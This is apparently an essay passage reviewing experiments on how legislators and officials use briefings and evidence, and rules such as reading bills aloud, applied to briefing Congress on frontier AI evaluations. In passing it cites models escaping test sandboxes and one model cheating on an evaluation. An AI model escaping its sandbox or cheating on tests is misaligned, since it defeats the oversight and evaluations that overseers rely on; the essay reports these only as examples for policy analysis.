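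The college lobbyists contacted legislators by email and, in one year, also by post. In two of the three experiments, a college's in-house lobbyist asked all the legislators to tweet in support of two items in the state budget. Half of them were also sent a page of research about one item, and the other half a page about the other item. Legislators tweeted support in about 13 of 416 cases without the research and in about eight with it. In the last experiment, the president of a trade association emailed 96 legislators about student aid and did not email another 100. Nobody in either group tweeted.

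These three results are a weaker test of briefings than they appear to be. In the first two, everyone got a request to tweet, so the experiments measured only what the extra page of research added. Few legislators tweeted, and some may have supported the colleges without saying so in public. Some offices did read the emails, and one aide promised to show the message to a senator who had been ill. But many others may never have opened it, and the experiments can't show how its contents would have affected them.

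The same paper concludes that the information did work when a nonpartisan staffer delivered it. The raw cosponsorship rate was 26.7% after the staffer's briefings and 16.3% in the control group, but by chance the staffer had briefed unusually many legislators on two bills that were popular anyway. After Camp and colleagues corrected for this, the effect fell to 4.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from roughly minus two to plus ten, so the 2016 experiment alone doesn't show that staff briefings worked.

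It also doesn't show that the staffer did better than the advocate. The 5.2-point gap between them comes from two uncertain estimates and could easily be due to chance. There was also only one staffer and one advocate, and the staffer, Zelizer, may have been better at explaining bills. He had designed the study and spent two sessions getting to know the legislature. The case for staff briefings depends mainly on the 2015 results. Combining both years gives an effect of 4.5 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

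Other experiments suggest that the setting and the messenger matter. Camp and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Christian Grose and others in which lobbying an aide over dinner raised the legislator's public support for a budget item by 12 points, but lobbying an aide in the capitol building had no reliable effect. They also cite a 2020 experiment by Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's employee didn't make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though calls from constituents may have.

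AI companies that want to brief legislators about their own models will often get a meeting, but the legislators may discount what they hear. The comparison isn't exact, because the veteran and the staffer had the same information, whereas an AI developer knows things about its model that no congressional aide can find out independently. A legislator who discounts everything the developer says would lose some of that information. One solution is for a neutral person to present the developer's findings and say which of them nobody outside the company has checked.

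### What moved votes

The clearest effects on votes come from experiments that told legislators what voters wanted. Zelizer's dissertation describes two. In a 2009 study by Bergan, a grassroots campaign's emails supporting a bill on smoke-free workplaces made randomly chosen legislators 8 to 14 percentage points more likely to vote for it. In 2011 Butler and Nickerson reported that some legislators became up to 50 points more likely to vote against a tax cut after learning that their constituents opposed it.

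These effects are much bigger than Zelizer's five points on cosponsorship, and voting is more consequential than cosponsoring. But the legislators were learning about public opinion, not about whether the policy would work. A member of Congress who hears that most of her district wants stricter rules on AI has a strong reason to vote for them, even if she knows nothing about the models. Polling may therefore be more useful than a technical briefing for winning a vote, but it could make the law fit the actual risk less well, because voters haven't read the system cards either.

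### Researchers on call for Congress

The experiments discussed so far took place in the states. The best-known trial in the US Congress tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme developed by researchers at Pennsylvania State University. Its staff ask congressional offices what evidence they need, prepare a network of researchers to answer quickly, and try to keep the offices and researchers working together, as Green, Crowley and Scott explained in *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2019). This programme lets the offices choose what to ask, whereas Zelizer chose what to tell each legislator.

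In a pilot, ten offices made 79 requests, about eight each, for written briefs, speakers and analyses of policy on children and young people. That is a good level of interest, though ten offices can't represent Congress. The programme then expanded, and its developers began a randomised trial in 2019. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* reports that the programme affected how policymakers used research evidence in legislation, and claims that no method of increasing evidence-informed policymaking had been "experimentally proven effective" before.

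If so, the trial reached a higher step than Zelizer's briefings, because the wording of legislation is closer to the law than a signature is, though a change in wording does not necessarily make a better law. The Penn State group and its partners have developed two ways to measure the use of research in Congress, a questionnaire that they gave to 80 congressional staff and a method of coding the text of bills. Long, Green and colleagues describe both in *Proceedings from the 13th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination* (2020). Staff may exaggerate how much research they use because people don't like to admit ignoring it. The text of a bill is stronger evidence, but an aide can add a reference to a study after the sponsor has already decided what the bill will do, and most bills never become law.

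This approach might still suit AI better than a single briefing. A new system card can appear every few weeks, and an aide who already knows an independent evaluator can ask them about it the same day. But far fewer people can interpret a frontier evaluation than study children, and some of them work for the developers or depend on them for access. A programme for AI would have to find enough independent experts and pay for their time.

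### The AI experiment

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States about AI policy. They chose at random which kind of message each office received. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial-recognition error, or that of the competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information in a factual style. The control group received only background on the think tank.

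The emails linked to a story or fact sheet and invited offices to a webinar. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. A popular account of the study on the Living Library puts the figure for stories at 30%. By either figure, stories did about as well as expert information, which surprised the researchers because people who work on AI policy put so much weight on technical expertise.

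These percentages are relative increases, like Zelizer's 60%, so their practical importance depends on how many offices respond to a plain email. If 30 in 1,000 offices clicked, a 28% increase would bring the number to about 38, and a 34% increase to about 40. The 30 is an invented figure, but response rates to unsolicited email tend to be low. The results do not mean that a good story would get a third of all legislators to read about AI.

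Clicks are also weak evidence that a briefing affected a decision. A click shows that someone opened the material, and attending a webinar shows somewhat more engagement, but in either case the person may have been an aide, an intern or a legislator. Schiff and Schiff didn't measure whether anyone understood the material, changed their mind or supported a bill. Clicks don't show which policy an office favors. A legislator who reads about Robert Williams may want to restrict facial recognition, while one who reads about China may want less regulation so that American companies can move faster.

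When the researchers compared these two themes, offices engaged as much with the ethics of AI as with its economics, and LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that this was true regardless of party. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to brief both Republicans and Democrats on harm from AI. However, the two parties could attend the same webinar and still draft opposing bills, because it is easier to share an interest in a topic than to agree on what to do about it.

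Engagement was higher in more professional legislatures, which typically meet for longer and have more staff, and in states with less experience of AI policy. Both patterns make sense, since larger staffs have more time to open emails and legislators new to AI policy have more to learn. They lead to opposite predictions for Congress, which has far more staff than any state legislature but is no longer new to AI. Its members also receive a lot of competing mail. The study came out in 2023, before many of the events that made AI a major political subject, so a message that stood out then might get little attention now.

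It makes sense for a briefing on a frontier evaluation to include both a short account of an actual incident and the test results. The account could persuade an office to open the document, and the results could then show how typical the incident is. But the legislator may remember only the incident, and a vivid case of a model breaking out of its test environment, though true, doesn't show how often that happens.

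### The highest step each experiment moved

The table orders the experiments by the highest outcome the treatment changed, starting with those that changed none. "None" means the researchers either found no clear effect or didn't measure any outcome beyond engagement.

| Experiment | What legislators or their offices received | Highest outcome moved | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff, AI emails | A story or expert information | None, but more offices opened the material | Large sample, but measured only engagement |
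| Camp and colleagues, four lobbying experiments | Briefings from an advocate, or emails from lobbyists | None | Fair for the advocate, weaker for the emails |
| Yan, interest-group calls | A phone call from the group's employee | None | One study |
| Grose and others, social lobbying | A lobbyist's case, made to an aide over dinner | Public position | One study of one budget item |
| Zelizer, caucus discussions | A colleague's presentation of a bill | Public position | Fair for those who attended, weak for the rest |
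| Zelizer, staff briefings | A one-page report and a conversation | Public position, and perhaps the vote on one flawed bill | Good for cosponsorship, weak for the vote |
| Bergan, smoke-free workplaces | Emails from a grassroots campaign | Vote | One bill, and about political support, not expertise |
| Butler and Nickerson, tax cut | Constituents' opinions | Vote | Large effect, but only for some legislators |
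| Research-to-Policy Collaboration | Researchers who answer an office's questions | Text of legislation | Randomised in Congress, but use of research is not proof of a better law |

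## How officials weigh evidence once they have it

Zelizer gained about one extra cosponsor for every 20 legislators he briefed, so nearly all of them did what they would have done anyway. Some may not have listened, but others may have listened closely and kept the same opinion. A legislator may misread results she dislikes, trust an unreliable figure as much as a reliable one, or fail to see how much a large effect matters. Researchers have tested all three possibilities in experiments on local politicians and civil servants.

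### The same table with and without labels

Motivated reasoning means interpreting information so that it supports a conclusion one already prefers. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues tested for it in *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017) by emailing a survey to all 2,445 city councillors in Denmark, 954 of whom answered. Danish councils are responsible for schools and roads, and councillors disagree about how much of this work private suppliers should do. The researchers asked each councillor's opinion on this, then later showed some of them a small table of fictitious figures.

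| | Satisfied parents | Dissatisfied parents |
|---|---|---|
| School A | 107 | 32 |
| School B | 47 | 9 |

Councillors were asked which of two schools performed better. School A had more satisfied parents, but School B had the higher satisfaction rate, 84% against 77%, so a councillor who looked only at the number of satisfied parents would choose the wrong school. Other councillors saw the same numbers with the schools labelled "public school" and "private school". The researchers randomly assigned the better figures to one of the two. They also ran a version about road maintenance.

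Without political labels, about a quarter of the councillors got the answer wrong, and their views on private suppliers made no clear difference. With labels, 2% to 16% of the councillors whose views best fit the correct answer got it wrong, compared with 39% to 62% of those whose views conflicted with it most. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. The difference in one of the four comparisons, on roads, could be due to chance.

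Baekgaard and colleagues expected that more evidence would make councillors more likely to accept an unwelcome answer. In another experiment, they gave councillors one, three or five rows of figures on how patients recovered after an injury or operation, and every row favoured the same provider by about the same margin. When the private provider was better, 77% of the strongest supporters of private provision got the answer right with one row and 92% with five. Among the strongest supporters of public provision, the share fell from about 49% to 42%, a drop that could be due to chance. The gap between the two groups grew from 28 to 50 percentage points. It grew by a similar amount when the public provider was better, but that increase was not statistically significant.

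The result suggests that the extra rows mainly helped people who already liked the answer, though it is too weak to show that extra evidence makes politicians less accurate. Adding more test results to an AI briefing may therefore have little effect on the members its organisers most want to persuade.

The councillors were about as biased as a sample of 1,006 Danish citizens who took the same survey. But the later *Motivated reasoning and policy information* reports in its subtitle that politicians are "more resistant to debiasing interventions than the general public", and *Biased by Design?*, a summary of the research, adds that they are more likely to double down on their beliefs. Christensen and Moynihan point out that people can also avoid a table's conclusion without misreading it, by playing down its importance. A legislator might accept that a model broke out of a sandbox and then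 dismiss the test as artificial.

Some evidence is more encouraging. Toma and Bell, whose experiment is described later in this section, cite a 2021 study by Jonas Hjort and others in which Brazilian mayors wanted information about which programmes work, and some adopted a policy after receiving evidence about it, though the effects were arguably modest. The policy was a reminder letter to taxpayers, and the researchers supplied a template, so a mayor who believed the evidence could easily act on it. Dahlmann and Petersen, two of the Danish researchers, argue in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that evidence will prevail in the long run, because few politicians can stay credible while denying clear evidence for years. This is their opinion rather than a result of their experiment, and years may be too long to wait in AI policy.

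The Danish survey may also exaggerate the problem. The figures were fictitious, a wrong answer had no consequences, and councillors couldn't answer "don't know". Some may have used the question to show which side they were on. The results are probably most relevant to AI questions on which members have already taken sides.

### Good news and uncertain numbers

A legislator with no preferred answer still has to decide how far a new result should change her mind. The standard method, Bayesian updating, takes a weighted average of what she believed before and what the evaluation found:

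new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

The weight k runs from 0 (ignoring the result) to 1 (adopting it completely). In the simplest case, k is the squared standard error of her old estimate divided by the sum of that and the result's squared standard error. A standard error is roughly a quarter of the width of a 95% confidence interval. A more precise result therefore deserves more weight.

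To use invented numbers, suppose a legislator thinks an AI model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task by 2 percentage points, with a standard error of 3. Two evaluations then both report a headline figure of 10 points.

| | Evaluation A | Evaluation B |
|---|---|---|
| Headline result | 10 points | 10 points |
| 95% confidence interval | 8 to 12 | −8 to 28 |
| Standard error | 1 | 9 |
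| Weight the result deserves (k) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Her new estimate if she uses the interval | 9.2 points | 2.8 points |
| Her new estimate if she ignores it and always goes halfway | 6 points | 6 points |

If she ignores the intervals, she can't tell the evaluations apart, so she reacts too little to A and too much to B. If she would support a new rule for any effect above 5 points, she would support it after B on very thin evidence. With a threshold of 8 points, she would reject the rule after A, even though A had clearly shown an effect that large.

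She may still need to act when the interval is wide. Her old estimate implied a 16% chance that the true effect was above 5 points, and after B that chance is 22%. A 22% chance could justify a precaution if the harm would be catastrophic.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, estimated k for real people. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at the headquarters and workshops of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mainly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff, and the rest were aid agency staff or researchers. Each participant estimated the likelihood of various effects of a school-enrolment programme. Vivalt and Coville then showed participants hypothetical results that were better or worse than the participants had expected, with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none, and asked for new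 estimates.

People moved further towards good news than bad. In one analysis, k was about 0.17 higher for good news, but when Vivalt and Coville included only values of k between 0 and 1, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. The evidence that people neglected uncertainty was weaker, and was statistically significant in only one of three analyses. Only 55% of the answers implied a k between 0 and 1, so many respondents either used the survey's sliders imprecisely or reasoned in some other way.

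Vivalt and Coville calculated that someone with these biases who saw six typical studies would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, while an unbiased reader would expect 4.1. The biased reader's range of uncertainty would also be 31% too narrow, so overconfidence was a bigger problem than optimism. Policymakers were already more certain than researchers before they saw any results, even though they knew less about the programmes.

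The participants did give uncertainty some weight. In another part of the study, 308 of them divided money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. The average share for cash transfers was 36.4%, and people who saw wide confidence intervals for the transfers gave them 8.4 percentage points less. Vivalt and Coville roughly estimate that the cut would have been 14.5 points if people had read the intervals correctly.

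It is unclear whether legislators would also overreact to good news about AI. *Belief updating* found no such bias in a laboratory experiment in which the news affected only how much money people would receive. In a study of climate change, people who strongly believed in man-made warming responded far more to bad news than to good news, according to The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change*. A legislator who already fears AI might likewise respond far more to an alarming evaluation than to a reassuring one.

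Sample sizes may convey uncertainty better than confidence intervals do. Vivalt and Coville asked 877 online workers how many tokens they would pay for the results of various studies. An unbiased reader would have paid about eight times as much for the most precise study as for the least precise. When the workers saw 95% confidence intervals, they offered 22 tokens for the most precise study and 17 for the least precise. When they saw the equivalent sample sizes, they offered 26 and 15. Many evidently didn't understand what an interval was, because they also offered more for a 99% interval than for a 95% interval that contained the same information.

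This is a reason for AI briefings to state how many times the evaluators ran a test. But a sample size captures only the uncertainty from having few observations. METR could not have settled whether to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure or success by running more attempts.

### Displays that make size easier to judge

Officials also have trouble judging how much a large effect is worth. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked 191 US federal employees for the highest cost at which they would fund each of six hypothetical programmes. The descriptions varied at random in how many people a programme reached, how long its effects lasted, and whether it achieved its final goal or only an intermediate step, so some versions had 1,000 times the impact of others.

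The officials valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much, which is an elasticity of 0.33. An elasticity of 1 would mean that their valuations rose in proportion to impact. They were more sensitive to how long the effects lasted than to how many people benefited.

Toma and Bell tested two ways of helping officials weigh evidence. One showed two versions of a programme side by side on the same screen. The other was a calculator that converted each possible cost into an annual cost per person helped, which officials could have worked out themselves from the information they already had.

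| Display | Elasticity | Value of 1,000 times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| One programme at a time | 0.33 | About 10 times as much |
| With the calculator | 0.53 | About 40 times as much |
| Two versions side by side | 0.59 | About 60 times as much |

Low sensitivity can be reasonable, since an official may value launching a programme at all, or care about who benefits as well as how many. But if preferences explained everything, a calculator shouldn't have changed the answers. The side-by-side result is a little less convincing, because showing people two versions that differ only in impact also hints that they should value them differently. Only 13% of the officials invited took part, and none was spending real money.

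It isn't clear whether experience makes officials more sensitive to impact. Toma and Bell found that officials with more experience of similar decisions were more sensitive, but the World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, a summary of the research, reports no correlation between sensitivity and experience of evaluation. Long-serving members of Congress may therefore still need evidence to be displayed clearly.

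The side-by-side format would be easy to apply to AI. The 3.1% sandbox result for Claude Mythos 5.2 means little to most people without the 39% for Mythos 5 beside it. The presenter's choice of comparison matters, though, since the same 3.1% that looks reassuring next to 39% looks alarming next to zero. A calculator would be much harder to build. Toma and Bell could multiply known quantities to get the number of people helped, but there is no agreed formula for turning sandbox escapes into expected harm.

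### AI experts who read about AI risk

The closest experiment on AI tested whether a short reading changed experts' views of its risks. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with graduate-level or professional experience in machine learning, and 111 took part. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. About two-thirds of the participants were academic researchers, most of the rest worked in industry or AI safety, and none took part as a legislator.

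Each participant rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Three of the passages warned about dangerous technology. One by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend. An older essay by Bill Joy focused on other technologies, and a passage by Leopold Aschenbrenner described a dramatic near-future scenario. The baseline was a WIRED article about AI misuse that didn't mention human-level AI or extinction.

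Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and very different passages had similar effects. Participants found Russell's passage the most convincing. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so Field could have detected only fairly large differences. Reading an extract for five minutes is also a weak test of whether evidence can change an expert's mind.

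People who knew the terms used in AI safety research tended to be more worried about AI risk, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with that research. That may be true, but the connection was fairly weak, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to study its dangers. The readings give little reason to think that a brief introduction would remove the difference in concern.

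Some participants gave sensible reasons for not being persuaded. One objected to extrapolating from trends on a graph, and another complained, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." A system card would address the second complaint better than an essay would, because it contains test results.

Legislators might react differently from these experts. Most know less about AI, so a reading could teach them more, but they also have parties and voters to consider. A live demonstration of an unsafe model could affect them more than any text.

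### When not moving is reasonable

A legislator may have good reasons not to change her vote after hearing the evidence. She can accept that a private school has more satisfied parents and still prefer public schools because she cares about who gets a place. She can also believe that a model is dangerous and oppose a bill because she thinks it would give a government agency too much power. Julian Christensen, one of the Danish researchers, said in Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* that politics will probably never be "a mechanical process based entirely on facts". It shouldn't be, because facts alone can't settle how much risk a country should accept in return for faster growth.

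Legislators also represent people who may disagree with the experts. If a member promised voters she would oppose new regulation, one evaluation may not justify breaking that promise. She should still be able to say accurately what the evaluation found.

Doubts about a source can also justify a smaller change of mind. In the invented example, evaluation A should move the legislator from 2 points to 9.2. Suppose the developer ran the evaluation, and she thinks its figures could easily be wrong by another 3 points in either direction. If she treats that as an additional standard error of 3, her estimate should rise only to 5.8, close to the 6 she would reach by ignoring the confidence interval. An observer who saw only her reaction to A couldn't tell whether she distrusted the source or ignored the interval. Her reaction to B would help show which, because her estimate should then be only 2.7,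 while someone who ignores intervals would again say 6. If she suspects specifically that the company understates the danger, her doubts should raise her estimate of the risk.

Baekgaard and colleagues considered a similar defence of the Danish councillors, that someone who has seen private schools do badly for years might reasonably give one small table little weight. But the survey asked which school was better according to the figures shown, and past experience has no bearing on which percentage is higher. The researchers also argue that this defence doesn't explain why attitudes seemed to matter more as evidence was added. That argument is weaker because the increase was statistically significant in only one of the experiment's two halves.

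Values and constituents can therefore justify an unchanged vote, but not a wrong answer about what a test found. To distinguish the two, whoever runs a briefing could ask members what the results show before asking what they would do about them. They could also show the results before naming the developer or any bill, much as the Danish researchers removed the words "public" and "private". Members could then read the numbers before knowing which side they support, although those who follow AI might guess the company, and members would need its name before deciding how far to trust the figures.

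## Rules that make decision-makers read or consider an assessment

Summaries, trusted colleagues and briefings mostly help legislators who want to know what an assessment found. A rule could require engagement from those who don't want to know or never find the time. An engagement mandate is a rule requiring someone, before a decision, to deliver a report, hold or attend a briefing, consider findings, or certify that they have read something.

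The best-documented mandates are not about AI. They differ in what they require, who checks compliance, and what happens when someone breaks them. The strictest one in the table, the *Read the Bills Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), is only a proposal.

| What the rule demands | Example | Who checks | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Agencies' reports to Congress | Committees, and the House Clerk for some reports | Usually a complaint at most |
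| Waiting | The House's 72-hour rule | Any member can object | Nothing, if the majority waives the rule |
| Reading aloud | Bills in the Senate | Any senator can insist | The Senate can't move on until the clerks finish |
| Attendance | A majority of members present while a clerk reads (proposed) | The chamber, then the courts | The law has no force |
| Consideration by judges | Risk scores in Kentucky bail decisions | Mainly the judge | Very little |
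| Consideration by agencies | Environmental impact statements | The courts | The agency may have to redo its work |
| Consideration by legislators | Iowa's minority impact statements | The legislature | Debate should wait for the statement |
| Certification | A sworn statement of having read the bill (proposed) | Prosecutors and the courts | A possible perjury charge, and the law has no force |

### Reading a bill aloud

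Senators normally agree to skip the reading of a long bill, but any one of them can refuse. Republicans refused during the fight over a climate bill and revived the tactic about a decade later, in 2021, according to *GOP taps cap-and-trade playbook to slow COVID-19 bill* (Koss, 2021). Two prominent cases have occurred since then.

| | March 2021 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bill | COVID-19 relief | Tax and spending |
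| Who insisted on the reading | Ron Johnson (R) | Chuck Schumer (D) |
| Length of the bill | 628 pages | 940 pages |
| Length of the reading | 10 hours 43 minutes | 15 hours 55 minutes |
| Vote to take up the bill, before the reading | 51–50 | 51–49 |
| Vote to pass it, after the reading | 50–49 | 51–50 |

The 2021 reading time comes from NBC San Diego, and the 2025 time is calculated from the start and finish times in the Washington Examiner's *Senate clerks complete marathon reading of 940-page ‘one big, beautiful bill’*. Both readings took about a minute a page. The clerks in 2025 worked in 30-minute shifts through the night.

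Neither reading seems to have changed a vote. In 2021, the votes before and after the reading split along party lines, and the total fell only because one Republican was absent. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Sen. Ron Johnson halts action on stimulus bill* said that day that the reading was unlikely to change any minds. In 2025, Rand Paul and Thom Tillis were the only Republicans who voted against taking up the bill (Pero 2025, *‘One Big Beautiful Bill’ Clears Senate Hurdle Amid Republican Defections*). Susan Collins joined them in voting against passage, but she had said before the reading that her vote to take up the bill didn't predict her vote on passage.

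The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws from the 2025 bill two days after clerks finished reading the bill aloud. The reading probably wasn't the reason, because almost four weeks earlier Marjorie Taylor Greene had publicly regretted voting for the bill in the House without noticing the ban.

The rule has no effect mainly because it makes clerks read but doesn't make senators listen. Fox News' *Senate reads entire Trump budget bill on floor* reported that Schumer said Republicans hadn't read the bill, "so we're going to make them", but he had no power to do that, and Republican senators could go home. The senator who demands the reading may be the one most likely to hear all of it. Johnson, who had opposed the 2021 bill from the start, told reporters that he stayed in the chamber for the whole ten hours, according to Deseret News (2025). Bills are also hard to understand by ear, since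 much of the text replaces a few words in some other law. A system card full of tables would be even harder to follow.

Reading a text aloud can also reduce the time for debate. Causes noted that the Senate cut debate from 20 hours to three after the 2021 reading. Senators therefore spent more than three times as long on the reading as on the debate.

Johnson argued, fairly, that nobody has time to read massive bills when Congress rushes them. But Litke (2021), in *Johnson flips position on last-minute bills now that Dems are in charge*, points out that he made no such objection in 2017, when his own party brought a tax bill to a vote with handwritten changes in its margins. An Associated Press story carried by PBS (2025) described the 2025 reading as one of the minority's tools for delaying a bill it couldn't stop. Senators in both parties seem to value the rule mainly because it delays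 the majority.

### Waiting periods

House rules generally require that members have a bill's text for 72 hours before they consider it. The majority can waive the requirement when it approves the terms of debate, and it tends to do so when it is in a hurry, which is when members most need the time. The rule still has some value because waiving it takes a public vote, and when the House does wait, aides, journalists and lobbyists have three days to find provisions that members have missed.

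Legislators don't always read a bill even when they have time to, though. A House committee published the ban on state AI laws about ten days before the House passed it, and Greene still didn't know about it.

Sen. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has proposed a much longer wait for the Senate. In a statement, his office (2020) described a rule under which senators would wait one legislative day for every 20 pages of a bill. The wait would have been 32 legislative days for the 2021 relief bill and 47 for the 2025 tax bill. At two minutes a page, 20 pages take about 40 minutes to read, so the rule would give busy senators ample time. Senators could waive it only by a three-fifths majority after three hours of debate. One party rarely holds 60 of the 100 seats, so the minority could usually block a waiver. The rule would be much harder to evade than the House's, but it would also let opponents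 delay any long bill for weeks.

A simple majority can often bypass the Senate's rules. The day after the 2025 reading, senators voted 51 to 48 to waive an objection that the bill broke one of these rules, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery (2025). They also voted 53 to 47 to uphold a ruling that the text complied with part of a budget law. The bill's supporters therefore decided whether it followed the rules.

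### Swearing to have read the bill

Paul's Read the Bills Act combines almost every kind of mandate. Both chambers would have to publish a bill online at least seven days before the final vote. A clerk would then read the whole text aloud while a majority of the chamber's members were physically present. Before voting yes, each member would have to sign a statement, under penalty of perjury, that he or she had attentively listened to the entire reading or read the entire bill. Neither chamber could waive these steps, even by unanimous consent.

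Members who vote no would not have to sign anything, so a legislator who hasn't read a bill could lawfully vote against it but not for it. This would favour existing law. It would make it harder to pass a law that restricts AI developers, and equally hard to pass one that stops states from restricting them. If the Act had been in force in May 2025, Greene could have voted no, read the budget bill and perhaps found the ban, or signed without reading it. The threat of prosecution might have put her off signing, but prosecutors would have trouble proving that a member who turned every page wasn't paying attention. The Constitution also protects members from being questioned outside Congress about their speeches and debates, which might block a prosecution altogether.

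A sworn, signed record would at least show who claimed at the time to have read a document, before that claim became embarrassing or useful. Nobody could establish this afterwards for the Iraq NIE.

Under the Act, a law passed without following the procedure would have "no force or effect". People harmed by its enforcement could sue, as could members of Congress and constituents whose own representative or senator had failed to comply. This sanction is much more serious than a perjury charge, and it may be too strong, because one missing statement could arguably invalidate a whole law. An AI company that disliked a safety statute would therefore have good reason to search the records for a mistake.

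The ban on waivers probably would not hold, because Congress can repeal or amend any statute and the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules. Courts have also traditionally accepted the signatures of the presiding officers as proof that Congress passed a bill properly. Sen. Rand Paul's office announced in 2020, and again in a 2023 statement, that he had reintroduced the Act. The current version went to a Senate committee on the day he introduced it, and wtfvote.us' tracking page, *Read the Bills Act*, lists no vote on it, so it is not known how members would behave under it.

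The Act would also require any bill that amends a law to include the existing section in full, the changes, and the section as amended. This might help readers more than the sworn statement would, because a member could see what the bill does without looking up the older law. But the Act covers only bills and resolutions, so it would not require legislators to read the risk assessment that led to an AI bill.

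### A recommended decision for judges

Judges' bail decisions are easier to study than laws, because judges make thousands of similar decisions and courts record them. In Kentucky, a court official interviews a person after an arrest and presents the case to a judge by phone, usually within a day. The judge decides in a few minutes whether the person must put up money to leave jail before trial.

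Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 of these decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. During that period, officials used a checklist to estimate the risk that a person would miss court or be arrested again. The checklist gave up to 24 points, mostly for criminal history. The judge heard only the risk level: low for 0 to 5 points, moderate for 6 to 13 and high for 14 or more.

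A law that took effect in June 2011 required judges to consider the risk level, which officials had previously been free to leave out of the call. The law also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. A judge who disagreed could still require money bail by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright compared the change in decisions for people at low or moderate risk with the change for people at high risk, for whom the law made no recommendation. Decisions not to require money rose by about 50% in the low and moderate groups. Before the law, judges had released people without requiring money in 32% of all cases, so an increase of this size would raise that share to roughly half.

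To find out how much of this came from the duty to consider the score, Albright compared people just either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk. Both groups had the same recommendation, but judges heard a different risk level for each. Before the law, judges' decisions already differed between the two groups, by enough to suggest that judges used the risk level in about 80% of cases. The duty to consider it could therefore have made a difference in only about one case in five. After allowing for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for people near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

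A second check supports this. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people with only minor charges and no risk factors, whose "low" rating gave judges almost no new information.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. In a simplified version of Albright's model, a judge requires money when:

chance of misconduct if released × blame for it > chance that money bail keeps the person in jail × cost of detention to the judge

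Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of misconduct is 10% and the judge would take 100 units of blame for it, so the expected blame is 10. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the person in jail, and the judge counts detention as a harm of 16, so the expected harm is 8. Because 10 is more than 8, the judge requires money bail. Now suppose the law recommends release, so the legislature takes some of the blame for a bad outcome and the judge's share drops to 70. The expected blame falls to 7, and the judge releases the person even though the risk is still 10%. The data fit this account, but they don't show what the judges were thinking.

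The checklist can rank people by risk, but legislators had to decide how much risk to accept when turning scores into recommendations. About 90% of cases scored below the 14-point cut-off for recommending release. To match what judges were already doing, the cut-off would have had to be 4 points. Legislators would face the same choice with a rule that turned an AI risk level into a recommended action.

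The effect may not have lasted. Using data from more than a million criminal cases, Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the same law found a significant change in the bail that judges set but only a small increase in releases. Both changes wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Albright's data end two years after the law took effect, so they can't show whether its influence lasted longer. The statute is still important on paper. *Kentucky Pretrial Services Overview* (Darcy, 2026) lists the section on pretrial release as one of two main laws on the subject.

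Another Kentucky programme removed the judge's decision and automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) found that it cut total hours in detention by 43%. The share of people who missed court rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be due to chance. The programme covered less serious cases than the 2011 law, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But automatic release had a clearer reason to last, because officials didn't need to persuade a judge each time.

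A Kentucky judge decides alone, in minutes, on a type of case that will come up again the next day, under a law someone else wrote, whereas a member of Congress may vote on a major AI bill once in several years, with party leaders and voters watching. A duty to consider an assessment might have more effect in Congress than it did in Kentucky, since far fewer than 80% of legislators are likely to be using AI assessments already. However, a 210-page document is harder to consider than the one word a judge hears on a phone call.

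### Environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The agency must describe the likely harm and the alternatives, publish a draft and answer public comments. Opponents can sue if they think the statement is inadequate, and a court can order the agency to redo it.

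The law requires an agency to consider the evidence but doesn't dictate its decision. In the 1989 Methow Valley case, opponents of a ski resort in Washington State challenged the Forest Service's environmental impact statement. The Supreme Court ruled that the statute requires only a process. Once the Forest Service had properly described the harm, it could have approved the resort even if the valley would lose all its mule deer.

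In 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to examine these statements less strictly. The Seven County case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a remote part of Utah. The agency responsible wrote a statement of more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court thought it should have said more about the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court held that the agency didn't have to study separate projects, and that courts should largely defer to agencies on how much detail to include.

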